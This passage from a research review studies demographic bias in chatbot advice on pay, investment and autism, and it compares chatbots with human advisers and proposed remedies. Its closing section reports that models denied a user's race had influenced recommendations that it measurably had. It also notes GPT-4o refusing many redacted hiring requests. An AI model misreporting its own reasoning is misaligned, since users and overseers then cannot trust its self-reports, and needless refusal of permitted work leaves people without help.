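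*OP-Bench* (2026) reports that memory systems retrieved facts about the user even when they were irrelevant to the question, and that models gave those facts more attention than the question. Attention is an internal measure of how heavily a model weighs each part of its input, and an imperfect guide to what changes the answer. *OP-Bench* also reports that the answers became more agreeable. *PersistBench* (2026) tests 18 models for the same two risks.

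For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 800 American users of ChatGPT and Gemini to paste 13 identical questions into their own accounts, and compared the answers with those of models without memory. The questions included which credit cards to apply for and what to study at college. Asked which companies the user might like, the models without memory suggested Tesla 93 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the users' accounts. Memory may not explain all of this difference, because an app also adds its own instructions and may use the person's location. Half the people who started the survey dropped out.

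Laboratory tests therefore understate how much answers vary, but not necessarily the gaps between groups. Wang and colleagues recruited equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men, but their paper doesn't compare the four groups' answers. With about 100 people per group for each chatbot, even a 14-percentage-point difference in how often two groups got a suggestion might only just be statistically significant. Of the three ways they tried to imitate real accounts in the laboratory, giving the model a short profile of the user came closest to the variety of answers in real accounts, and sometimes exceeded it.

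### Names in ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI's own study is the largest test of a demographic cue stored in a chatbot's memory, although newer models have replaced all six it covered. Eloundou and colleagues took the first messages of 1.1 million real English-language chats and generated new answers as if ChatGPT had stored a different name for the user. They used 350 names that suggest a gender and, in most cases, one of four racial or ethnic groups. They left out the rest of each chat because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else.

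The researchers then had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers to the same message. For each pair, it judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype, and if so, which answer would have to go to the woman and which to the man. The researchers hid which name had received which answer because, when they had revealed it, GPT-4o had labeled almost any difference harmful, often even after they swapped the names.

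Some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. In one example, a user asks for projects for "ECE", which can refer to education or to engineering. If ChatGPT chose each meaning half the time whatever the name, a quarter of the pairs would give education projects to the woman and engineering projects to the man, and another quarter would do the opposite. Eloundou and colleagues therefore calculated

net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

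which would be zero in this case.

Across random chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1 percent for every model. It was highest for open-ended writing and exceeded 2 percent when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. The other models stayed below 1 percent on every task. GPT-4o's ratings of the answers' accuracy, clarity and general quality did not differ significantly by gender or race. The net rates were roughly 3 to 12 times higher before the last stage of training, which supports the earlier suggestion that later training can suppress label effects.

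The results for race are less reliable. On a sample of pairs, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.86 for gender stereotypes, 0.75 for stereotypes about Asian people, 0.67 for those about Black people and 0.34 for those about Hispanic people.

In GPT-4o mini, stereotyping was about twice as common when the name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in Custom Instructions, a profile that users write themselves. ChatGPT's hidden instructions described this profile as irrelevant to 99 percent of requests, which may explain the difference. OpenAI published those instructions so that others could repeat the test, but said that outsiders couldn't fully reproduce the memory feature. An outside study that imitates only the profile could therefore underestimate the effect.

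The real memory feature is also awkward to test. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), a study of political views, researchers repeated statements up to ten times in two ChatGPT accounts, but none were stored. They got ChatGPT to store statements only after changing their approach, and one fact still took eight prompts.

### What a low average can hide

An average over all chats can hide stereotyping in particular kinds of advice, because it includes many requests where gender hardly matters, such as fixing code. If career advice made up 1 percent of chats and had a stereotyping rate of 5 percent, it would add only 0.05 percentage points to the average. Eloundou and colleagues largely address this problem by examining 66 tasks separately, including career and medical advice, but none of their nine subject areas was personal finance.

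A more serious limitation is that GPT-4o judged one pair of responses at a time. Suppose ChatGPT told John to ask for $112,000 and Mary to ask for $110,000. A grader could reasonably dismiss the $2,000 difference as ordinary variation, even if men got the higher figure in most of 10,000 pairs. A very low rate of harmful stereotypes is therefore compatible with the salary and investment gaps that other researchers found.

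Eloundou and colleagues also used a second method, which can detect small differences by pooling many pairs of answers. GPT-4o judged that the answer to the woman used simpler language in 52.1 percent of pairs, where 50 percent would mean no difference. However, people often disagreed with GPT-4o about which answer was simpler, so the researchers treat this result as a demonstration of the method. Pooling recommended salaries or equity shares would avoid this disagreement, because comparing numbers requires no judgment.

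The study also changed only the user's name. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, a summary for the public, acknowledges that other information about users probably affects the answers too.

### Later tests

OpenAI still uses a version of the name test, described in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The user gives a male or female name in the first message and then makes one of more than 600 requests. OpenAI chose these requests because they had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.0093, GPT-5.3 Instant 0.0072 and GPT-5.5 Instant 0.0101 (lower is better). The differences weren't significant, so there is no sign of improvement over these three releases.

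The score of 0.0101 isn't comparable to the 0.1 percent from 2024, though it looks ten times worse. The requests are different, and OpenAI divides the score by ten as a rough adjustment for their difficulty.

More detailed user profiles can have larger effects. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models simulated memories of a privileged or a disadvantaged user, then asked them about other people's emotions, such as how someone named Kevin would feel about an unexpected promotion. They removed questions whose answers might reasonably depend on the user's background, which left 33. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

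| Model | No memory | Privileged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

For Claude and Llama, having any profile in memory mattered much more than whose profile it was. Each question is worth 3 points, so the gap between Claude's two users amounts to less than one question. Fang and colleagues also tested three models on requests for advice, such as what to do about anxiety before a presentation. As with salaries, the direction of the bias depended on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less likely to recommend the reactions experts preferred to women and non-binary users than to men, while a small Qwen model was more likely to recommend them to women and non-binary users.

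### Advice to users who disclose autism

Autism is a developmental condition rather than a demographic group in the usual sense, and it can be relevant to advice. For example, a person who finds noisy bars exhausting has a good reason to skip drinks after work. Some users mention their autism because they want different advice. But if the model has only the label to go on, its advice rests on a guess about what that user needs, as it does with gender.

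*Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) turned 12 stereotypes about autistic people into everyday dilemmas with two options. In one, colleagues are going out for drinks, and the tired user can decline and rest or join them and get to know the team. Six models wrote 120 variations for each stereotype. The same models then answered every variation ten times with a sentence such as "I am autistic" and ten times without it. To check that the dilemmas measured the stereotypes, the study included further runs in which the user claimed to have the stereotypical trait or its opposite, such as being introverted or extroverted. All the runs together produced 345,000 answers.

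Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining social invitations 74 percent of the time when the user disclosed autism and 15.5 percent of the time otherwise. The other five models advised declining about 1.7 to 2.1 times as often after disclosure. Most models also became more likely to advise staying home instead of going on a date, avoiding confrontations, and choosing something familiar over something new. Disclosure changed the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, but made little difference to advice on dilemmas about honesty or intelligence.

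Stereotypes seem to explain only part of this. If the models were just treating autistic users as introverts, disclosure should have mattered most in the dilemmas where introversion mattered most. Across all the stereotypes, the correlation between the effect of disclosure and the effect of the stereotyped trait averaged only 0.01 to 0.33, depending on the model. With only ten answers per version, though, noise would weaken any correlation. Wohn and colleagues suggest that the models may also have responded to autistic users with general caution, or with what an autistic person would supposedly want to hear.

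The dilemmas gave reasons for both options but didn't state which mattered more to the user, so, like the salary experiments, they can't show whether a clear goal would have removed the effect. Adding "I want to get to know my colleagues, and crowds don't bother me" would test this. The models also had to pick one option, whereas a normal answer might suggest a compromise, such as going for half an hour. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

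### How autistic users judged the advice

Wohn, who is autistic, then interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States. Each participant saw charts of the results and pairs of answers to the same request, one with disclosure and one without.

Several users called the change in advice stereotyping. One was furious that a model had advised an autistic user against asking someone out, because such advice could do real harm. Another objected to advice to hold back and blend in: "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Some critics accepted that autistic people often have the difficulties the models assumed, but complained that the models applied a group pattern to everyone in the group.

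Others found the caution helpful. One participant preferred it to being pushed into something that would lead to burnout, and another said it could make them feel more confident in their own judgement. A third thought the dating advice made some sense. Some people approved of the caution in one situation but found it patronising in another.

Participants also liked the style of many answers to autistic users, which gave more specific and practical steps, though some participants found them cold or clinical. Most participants, including some of the harshest critics, said they would tell a chatbot about their autism, and only one said they wouldn't. A model that ignored the disclosure would therefore also fail many of these users.

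### What users' approval can settle

Users know best what they want and what tone they like. If someone who needs rest is glad that a chatbot told them to stay home, the chatbot's assumption about their aim was correct. This doesn't justify giving the same advice to the next autistic user, who may be lonely and hoping for encouragement. A user's approval at the time is also weak evidence of long-term effects, since someone could feel right about declining each invitation and still end up without friends.

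Users' approval is much weaker evidence about facts and figures. A woman may be happy with a suggested salary that is thousands of dollars below the one suggested to a man, and if developers train the model on her approval, they will reinforce the gap.

Participants in the autism study could compare both versions of the advice, but they knew which was which, and the researchers had chosen the examples. Explanations also influenced them. One participant assumed from a chart that the model was being condescending, then changed their mind after reading an explanation that cited the autistic person's comfort. A reassuring explanation can lead people to approve of the advice whether or not it describes what changed the advice.

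People's opinions about chatbot memory have similar limits. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of software development with 20 participants, people generally liked personalisation when it saved effort or used relevant information. Some were less comfortable when ChatGPT carried personal facts into unrelated conversations. Participants could judge whether a stored fact seemed appropriate, but they could not tell what the answer would have been without it.

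In a Harris Poll sponsored by the career-advice company Ruth AI, 43 percent of those who had asked AI about careers or pay thought their race, gender, ethnicity or sexual orientation had influenced the answer, according to the trade news site HR Dive. This figure measures how many people suspected an influence, not how often there was one, and the influence they had in mind could have been welcome or unwelcome. More than three-quarters of adults in the poll didn't know that AI can give biased career and salary advice. When pollsters told people that AI can recommend lower salaries to women and people of colour, half said they were disappointed and a third were angry, while 16 percent didn't mind.

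A blind comparison would be more informative. Researchers could have the chatbot answer a user's own question twice, once with the demographic label and once without it, and ask the user which answer better serves their goal, without revealing which is which. If autistic users usually chose the answer written for an autistic person, the label would be helping them. For salary questions, researchers would also need to check both suggested salaries against market pay, because a user who doesn't know the market could easily prefer the lower one.

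## Human advisers tested in the same way

A chatbot that recommends fewer stocks to a woman may be adding a bias she wouldn't have met elsewhere, copying one that human advisers already have, or treating her more fairly than they would. Finding out which requires testing human advisers in the same way. The answer matters to people choosing between a chatbot and a human adviser, and to developers trying to find the source of the gap. A similar bias in human advisers would not excuse the chatbot's, because the right advice depends on the client's aims and circumstances.

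Three studies of human financial advisers allow a rough comparison. They offer no baseline for advice about pay or health.

### Undercover clients in Hong Kong

In *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?* (2024), Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues sent trained male and female auditors to pose as clients at 65 advisory firms in Hong Kong. All of them said they were investing the same sum for retirement, with the same time horizon. Each also played one of eight roles, which combined high or low risk tolerance, high or low confidence, and a plan to retire in Hong Kong or possibly in Canada. A risk-tolerant auditor said they could afford to lose some money, while a cautious one asked for something safe. The researchers also prepared answers to the risk questionnaires that advisers often give new clients. Equal numbers of men and women played each role, so the two groups' stated goals and constraints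 matched.

The study also used a standard for bad advice that didn't depend on the client's tastes. It counted advice as undiversified if the adviser recommended only individual risky securities, such as shares in two or three companies. No risk preference justifies such advice, because a client who wants high risk can get it from a broad fund of volatile stocks without depending on a few firms.

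At securities firms, which trade on the stock exchange for their clients, 43 percent of women's visits and 39 percent of men's ended in undiversified advice, a difference that chance could easily produce. At financial planning firms, 14 of 38 visits by women (37 percent) and 5 of 37 by men (14 percent) ended that way. The securities firms gave men and women similarly poor advice, while the planners gave men much better advice than the securities firms did and women only slightly better advice.

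The next table shows the estimated chance of undiversified advice from planners, adjusted for the auditors' age, education, wealth and trading experience.

| Role played | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 54% | 19% |
| Low confidence | 26% | 8% |
| High risk tolerance | 52% | 16% |
| Low risk tolerance | 29% | 13% |

The gap was 35 points for confident auditors and 18 for unconfident ones, and only the first was significant at the 5 percent level. The difference between the two gaps is about as large as its standard error, so the claim that confident women fare worst is tentative. The evidence is clearer that stating a high risk tolerance didn't protect women, as it should have if planners had merely been guessing how much risk they would accept.

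Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that planners were guessing at something else. Advisers earn commission on each trade, so recommending several securities pays better than recommending one fund, but a client who recognises bad advice won't come back. In their model, an adviser lets the advice get worse until

extra commission × chance that the client stays = extra cost to the adviser

where the cost includes possible penalties and a bad conscience. If planners believe that women know less about finance, they expect women to stay, and the advice gets worse. This is statistical discrimination, but the guess concerns what the client will notice, not what she wants, so even an accurate guess couldn't justify the advice. A chatbot that earns no commission lacks this motive.

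An audit also isolates gender less well than swapping the label in a prompt, because the auditors were real people who differed in other ways. All the women were married, compared with about two-thirds of the men, and the women had less wealth and education. Adjusting for age, education, wealth and trading experience widened the planners' gap from 23 to 29 points, but the adjustment didn't account for marriage and used only 75 visits.

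### Costs and rebates at a German bank

Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Differences in Financial Advice*, studied the records of about 27,000 real meetings at a large German bank. Advisers steered women toward the bank's own expensive mixed funds more often than men, and gave women a rebate on the upfront fee less often. The *Supplemental Appendix* gives the averages before adjustment for differences between clients.

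| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that were for the bank's own mixed funds | 70.7% | 59.6% |
| Recommendations with a rebate on the upfront fee | 30.2% | 33.1% |
| Yearly cost of the recommended funds | 1.91% | 1.87% |
| Share of stocks in the recommended funds | 42.8% | 49.6% |

The men and women at these meetings had different circumstances. For example, the bank had recorded a very high risk tolerance for 21 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women, which could justify some of the difference in stocks. Adjusting for such characteristics and for the client's adviser reduced the gap to about 3 points for the bank's own funds and 2 points for rebates.

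The difference in yearly cost is only €4 on €10,000, but this understates the problem because men got more of the riskier funds, which generally cost more. Within a given risk category, women's funds cost more than men's, according to a 2020 draft of the paper.

Rebates are the most informative of these measures because nobody prefers to pay more for the same fund. But part of the gap may come from what clients say. In a separate survey, advisers estimated that men had negotiated 60 percent of the rebates they got and women 53 percent, with advisers offering the rest unprompted. If men get more rebates because they ask more often, the difference is an author effect, but it doesn't suggest that women want to pay the full fee.

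The researchers again attribute this to stereotyping. Female clients scored lower on average in financial literacy and confidence, and advisers seem to use gender to judge how much a client knows. If so, they will misjudge women who know a lot about finance, and those women should notice. The 2021 working paper, also called *Gender differences in financial advice*, found that women with more financial aptitude did reject recommendations more often, while men with more aptitude did not. This pattern would be odd if women simply liked these funds.

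Advisers sometimes relied less on the stereotype when they had better information about a client. Women whom the bank listed as academics got rebates at least as often as comparable men. But the data show no such reversal for women managers, and only about 2 percent of the women were academics.

### Pension advisers in Italy

Curi, Dibiasi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Differences in Pension Investment*, ran the human experiment closest to a label swap. They asked 196 pension advisers in northern Italy to advise a 25-year-old with a permanent job and take-home pay of €1,700 a month. Only the client's name varied, between Anna and Christian. Advisers recommended the fund's mainly-stock option 48 percent of the time for Anna and 73 percent of the time for Christian. The gap was 22 percentage points after adjusting for the advisers' own characteristics and their beliefs about the client.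 Advisers recommended that both clients save about the same share of their income.

These advisers get a fixed fee for each consultation, so commissions can't explain the gap. Their beliefs about risk tolerance can't explain it either, since they rated Anna's willingness to take risks at 5.3 out of 10 and Christian's at 5.1. According to the paper's estimates, advisers lowered their recommendation for a woman about as much as they would have for a client they rated eight points less willing to take risks. The advisers' ratings were also realistic. In a survey of local residents, women aged 25 to 40 described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks than men did.

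Still, when the researchers later asked for explanations, 42 of the 74 advisers who gave a usable answer pointed mainly to differences in what men and women prefer. They may have been thinking of something the questionnaire didn't measure, such as a stronger dislike of losses. As in the salary experiments, the request stated no goal or risk tolerance, so the results can't show whether the gap would have closed if Anna had stated hers.

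Curi and colleagues cite a 2024 study of human advisers by d'Astous, Gemmo and Michaud that also used vignettes but found no economically meaningful difference by gender.

### Telling advisers about the gap

After the first client, Curi and colleagues told a random half of the advisers that an earlier survey had found a gender gap in recommended investments. The other half read about clients' misconceptions about pensions. Each adviser then advised a second client of the same gender as the first, so no one could close the gap by repeating their first answer.

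The gap hardly changed among advisers who had read about misconceptions, but it disappeared among those who had read about the gender gap. The second group had only 85 advisers, however, and the difference between the two groups was significant only at the 10 percent level. The result is compatible with the gap closing completely or remaining more than half its original size.

By the end of the survey, every participant had read about the gender gap, so the researchers could look for a change among real clients. They compared 938 people under 50 who joined a pension fund after a consultation, either in the five months before the survey or in the five months after it began.

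| Clients who chose the mainly-stock option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 46.8% | 46.2% |
| Women | 31.4% | 38.1% |
| Gap | 15.4 points | 8.1 points |

The gap in these raw figures shrank by 47 percent. The paper's headline figure of about 60 percent comes from a statistical model, which estimates that the gap fell from 18.5 points to 7.1.

This is unusually good evidence for a cheap intervention because it measures what clients chose, not just what advisers wrote in a survey. The gap did not fall similarly around the same date in 2023 or 2024. But there was no comparison group of uninformed advisers, and only about half of the region's advisers took the survey. If those advisers saw half the clients, a 47 percent fall in the overall gap means their own gap almost vanished. A 60 percent fall would mean it reversed, unless they also told colleagues.

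Curi and colleagues conclude that the bias was unconscious, because advisers who had a good reason for the difference, or who were consciously prejudiced, would have had no cause to change their advice. This is plausible but not certain, since an adviser who thought the difference justified might still drop it to avoid looking sexist. The clients' matching ages, incomes and perceived risk tolerance are stronger evidence that the original gap was unjustified.

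### Comparing people with chatbots

The 22-point gap among pension advisers and the 1.8-point gap that Foltyn and Olsson found in chatbots measure different things, so comparing them does not show that chatbots are twelve times fairer.

| Advisers | What the client stated | Measure | Difference for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong financial planners | Goal, sum, horizon and risk tolerance | Chance of undiversified advice | 23 points higher |
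| Italian pension advisers | Age, job and income | Chance of a mainly-stock recommendation | 22 points lower |
| German bank advisers | Whatever came up in a real meeting | Share of stocks in the recommended funds | 7 points lower, unadjusted |
| 33 language models | Varying amounts of detail | Recommended equity share | 1.8 points lower |

A probability can be converted into a portfolio share if we know what each option contains. Suppose the four Italian options held 70, 45, 20 and 0 percent in stocks. These figures are invented but fit the regulator's definitions. The average recommendation would then be about 50 percent in stocks for Anna and 62 percent for Christian. This gap of roughly 12 points is about half the 25-point difference in raw recommendations, but several times the chatbots' gap.

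This makes it likely that the chatbots had a smaller gap than these particular advisers, but it doesn't show that chatbots in general reduce human bias. The Italian figure comes from one young client and fewer than 200 answers, and given sampling error alone, the raw difference could be from about 12 to 39 points. The chatbots also answered different questions, often with more information about the investor.

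The German difference in stocks is measured as a portfolio share, but it combines the adviser's response to gender with real differences between clients. It is therefore most comparable to the combined author and label effect in real users' questions. The two are still only roughly comparable, because the study of those questions measured how a year's advice changed a whole portfolio, while the bank's figure covers only the funds its advisers recommended.

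The direction of a gap is easier to compare than its size. The Italian advisers and most of the chatbots in the label-swap tests leaned toward safer investments for women, which is consistent with the models having learned the habit from people. But the Hong Kong planners more often gave women risky individual stocks, so human advisers have no single bias for a model to copy. When clients had stated a risk tolerance, the gap remained in Hong Kong, but the conjoint experiment with chatbots found no significant shift toward safer portfolios for women.

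Giving people and models the same cases removes most of these difficulties. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, put ten investor vignettes to 190 professional advisers and to versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and asked each to choose one of seven portfolios, from the safest (1) to the riskiest (7). The professionals' average choice was 3.68. The models chose safer portfolios, by 0.19 steps in the closest version and 1.15 in the most cautious. The vignettes mention the client's gender, but this result concerns caution toward all clients, not a gap between men and women. (The study also compares "biased" and "unbiased" prompts, but these differ in whether the model gets details about the human adviser, not the client.)

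If a chatbot recommends less in stocks to everyone than human advisers do, a change in the gender gap can easily be missed. Suppose a human adviser recommends 70 percent in stocks to a man and 60 percent to an otherwise identical woman, while a chatbot recommends 57 and 55 percent. The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to two, but a woman who switches to the chatbot is advised to hold less in stocks than before. Researchers therefore need to compare the gaps as well as the average recommendations.

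The German team has already built suitable material for such a test. In an experiment described in their appendix, 539 advisers rated ten client profiles, made up of five pairs in which the two clients differed only in gender. The advisers then rated six of the profiles again with the client's financial literacy and confidence scores added. Giving the same profiles to current chatbots would show whether gender affects their ratings more or less than it affects people's, and whether chatbots make better use of the scores, which should replace gender as a basis for the ratings.

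## Trials of remedies

Telling human pension advisers about the gender gap seems to have narrowed it. Similar instructions have worked less well on language models, though most tests concern decisions about people, such as hiring, rather than advice.

### Instructing the model to be fair

Neplenbroek and colleagues ran one of the few tests of a remedy on advice itself. They told Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.6 27B to reflect on biases from "inferred or stated user characteristics" and to treat every group fairly. They then repeated their earlier experiment with the PRISM conversations.

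| Subject | Significant group differences, before and after the instruction | Average gap between the most distinct groups, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 16 and 9 | 0.72 and 0.60 points |
| Benefits | 15 and 14 | 2.16 and 2.42 points |
| Salary | 18 and 18 | $334 and $336 |

The instruction helped with politics but made practically no difference to salaries or benefits. This is probably partly because much of the variation comes from what people talked about, and an instruction about user characteristics doesn't tell a model to ignore a conversation about luxury travel. Models also struggle to recognise the characteristics. When Kimi K2.6, a larger model, guessed seven traits from the same conversations, it did better than always guessing the most common group for only two of them, gender and English proficiency. It might work better to tell the model to disregard anything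 in earlier conversations that isn't relevant to the question.

Hiring studies have had similar results with more obvious cues. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models score Japanese CVs from 1 to 10. The models scored CVs with women's names 0.16 points higher on average, and telling them to disregard name and gender did not meaningfully reduce the overall gap. The standardised gap fell by about a quarter in GPT-4o but rose in Llama 3.3 70B. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that neither of two corrective prompts consistently reduced gender bias in hiring.

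These models were judging candidates for an employer, and in the Japanese study they favoured women, so the size of the effect may not carry over to advice. The difficulty probably does carry over, because in both cases the cue stays in the text and the model has to work out what it would have answered without it.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each answer with the same model's answer when the case didn't mention race or gender. They measured the difference in log-odds, where a difference of 1 means the odds of "yes" differ by a factor of about 2.7.

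| Instruction to GPT-4.1 | Average distance from the blind answer |
|---|---|
| None | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 |
| Estimate your answer if you didn't know them | 9.24 |

The instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups but moved individual answers further from the blind ones. A study that measured only group averages would therefore have recorded a modest success. The same could happen with advice if an instruction brought men's and women's salary figures closer together by making both worse. Researchers should compare the corrected figures with what the model recommends when the user doesn't state a gender.

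OpenAI found a lower rate of stereotyping for names in Custom Instructions, which is somewhat more encouraging. But both the wording that described the profile as mostly irrelevant and the name's position in the prompt may have mattered, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

### Removing the cue

In the hiring study by Hoffstedde and colleagues, removing the candidate's name eliminated nearly all of the gender effect. However, when a privacy filter replaced the names with a placeholder, GPT-4o unexpectedly refused 42 percent of the requests.

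The CVs suited this remedy because only the name differed between the male and female versions. People who ask for advice write their own requests, and their wording can also suggest their gender. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compares a plain request for an email about a mid-year review with one that says "let's" and "our team", a collective style that earlier research associates more with women. The collective version got an email in simpler language. People don't usually choose such wording deliberately, and deleting names and pronouns doesn't remove it. Software could rewrite every request in neutral prose, but it might also delete a patient's "maybe", which could be medically important.

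Removing demographic cues is harmful when the correct advice depends on them. In the earlier kidney example, a chatbot can't correctly interpret the creatinine result without knowing the patient's sex.

Leaving out demographic information can also give users advice that suits someone else. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked seven models, all now superseded, to recommend American universities and neighbourhoods. When the request gave no clue to the user's race, the recommendations resembled those for White users. A White user could therefore leave out their race and get similar recommendations, while a Black student who wanted a college with many Black students had to say so. The study measured the share of people of the user's own race in each recommended place. This doesn't show whether the advice was good, since many people don't choose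 a college or neighbourhood that way. Still, the result shows that an answer without demographic information isn't necessarily neutral.

Christian and Mazor tried a compromise that lets the model send a redacted request to a fresh copy of itself and read the reply. The copy can't use facts left out of the request. The models mostly accepted the copy's answer, but they didn't use the tool reliably. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted its copy in only 24 percent of cases, and a third of those redacted requests still contained gendered pronouns.

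For advice, a developer could have software redact the user's demographics and then require the model to justify any departure from the blind answer. In the kidney example, the model could cite the formula, but to justify a lower salary target for a woman, it would need evidence of something like backlash. Each answer would take at least one extra query, and clues in the user's writing style would remain. Christian and Mazor tested the method on decisions about people and on disputes where the model knew the user's opinion, so its value for advice is still unknown.

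### Asking before advising

Suppose a user writes, "I'm a woman, I'm 35, and I have $20,000 to invest. What should I do with it?" A chatbot might reply, "Since protecting your savings matters to you, put half in bonds and half in a broad stock fund, and consult a professional before taking more risk." The user never said that protecting her savings mattered to her.

Real answers contain similar assumptions. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) reports that answers for women included more traditional, safer investments and more suggestions to consult a professional. In one of Mahajan's paired examples from India, GPT-4o advised a man to build an emergency fund covering six months of expenses and a woman to build one covering at least three. If the model had assumed that women want more security, it should have recommended the larger fund to the woman.

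A better reply would be, "When will you need this money? If it lost a third of its value in a year, would you sell or wait? Do you have high-interest debts, or emergency savings? If you won't need it for thirty years and could wait out a fall, most of it could go into a broad stock fund. If you need it within five years, most of it should stay in savings or short-term bonds." This gives the user something useful immediately and shows which facts would change the advice. A man should get the same questions. Researchers would need to check that he does, because a model could still stereotype through its questions, for example by asking women about childcare and men about growth.

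Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, use a simple mathematical model to study when asking is worthwhile. Users belong to one of two clusters with opposite typical preferences, and each user departs from the typical preference on any point with a fixed probability. The user's benefit is

benefit = number of preferences − questions asked − wrong guesses

Suppose there are ten preferences, 70 percent of users belong to the larger cluster, and the chance of departing from the typical preference is 10 percent. If the chatbot can't ask any questions, its best policy is to treat everyone as a member of the larger cluster. The answer to a single question is usually enough to identify the right cluster.

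| Policy | Benefit to a user in the larger cluster | Benefit to a user in the smaller cluster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 9.0 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| Ask one question | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

The question makes typical users slightly less satisfied and the others much more satisfied. But if the larger cluster contained 90 percent of users, asking nothing would give an average satisfaction of 8.2, and any number of questions would lower it. A developer who maximised that average would then never ask, and one user in ten would keep getting bad advice. In this calculation, a question lowers satisfaction as much as one wrong guess. That may be reasonable for an email, but not for retirement savings, where a wrong guess does far more harm than a minute of typing.

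Clarifying questions also change how carefully people check the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions from the chatbot. Two of every three recommendations broke a stated requirement, such as having the lock installed within a week. People who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking and more often accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision the chatbot had asked about.

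This is a serious drawback for investment advice. A woman who has just described her risk tolerance may assume that the chatbot used it and not notice that the recommended equity share is still too low. The experiment didn't test whether having the chatbot ask questions narrows demographic gaps. Researchers could test this by having simulated men and women answer the chatbot's questions identically, then comparing the final advice with what the same model recommends without asking.

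### Supplying the goals in a structured prompt

A form can collect the same facts without a conversation. The evidence that this narrows gaps is indirect. More information about the investor shrank the gender gap in Foltyn and Olsson's tests, and the gaps were small in the conjoint experiment, where every prompt stated nine facts.

Choukhmane and colleagues tested a structured "academic" prompt that gave GPT-5.2 details of the person's finances and told it to plan over the whole life cycle and act in the user's best interest. The advice relied less on rules of thumb and kept spending steadier when income changed, but it didn't include more active rebalancing. These improvements apply to everyone and could occur without changing the gap between men and women. Adding the random gender labels to this prompt would show whether the 0.54-point label effect persists.

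Forms take effort, and they work only if the designer asks for the right facts. A salary form that records the job and experience but not the candidate's priorities would still leave the model to guess whether to emphasise parental leave. Born and colleagues therefore recommend that tests of remedies examine both the salary a model suggests and the terms it advises people to negotiate.

### Changing the model's internal representation

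Developers can also intervene inside the model. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a trait such as gender from the model's internal activity while it processes a conversation. They can then push that activity toward or away from the trait:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction associated with the trait

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) changed the user's demographic settings in Llama 2 13B, a model now long superseded. They generated a pair of answers to each of 30 questions, one with the gender setting pushed toward male and one toward female, and GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the settings 93 percent of the time. Changing a setting could also change the facts in an answer. The model had offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set the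 user's socioeconomic status to low, it answered that there were no direct flights.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, used the technique to correct three small models' mistaken inferences about users' identities. For example, when a user said he was male and then discussed clothing design, the model's internal representation of him shifted toward female. Pushing the representation back toward the stated gender countered the stereotype.

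This remedy corrects how the model represents the user, but not what it infers from that representation. If a model recommends fewer stocks to women, representing a user more accurately as a woman could worsen the advice she gets. For questions where gender is irrelevant, developers would need to push the representation toward no gender, then check that the advice matched the answer to the same request without a gender label.

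The method may also work less well outside constructed conversations. When Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on real conversations, the probes predicted users' traits poorly, with best scores of only around 70 out of 100 on balanced two-way choices, where guessing would score about 50. If the advice depends on the topic of conversation, removing a gender signal won't change it much. Users can't apply this remedy themselves because it requires access to the model's internals.

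### Showing users what the model assumes

The simplest way to get disclosure is to ask the chatbot. After each set of recommendations, Kantharuban and colleagues asked whether the user's race had influenced them. The answer was almost always yes when a non-White user had stated their race, but it was yes at most 7.7 percent of the time when the user had only implied it.

Many of the denials were misleading. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet denied considering a Black user's race, the neighbourhoods it had recommended were 17.1 percent Black on average, compared with 12.5 percent for users who gave no clue to their race. All seven models showed significant effects of this kind for non-White users. The answers were still somewhat informative, since the neighbourhoods averaged 36.5 percent Black when Claude said that race had mattered. But a user can't treat "no" as evidence that a recommendation was unaffected,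 so a sentence such as "I haven't taken your gender into account" would add little to investment advice.

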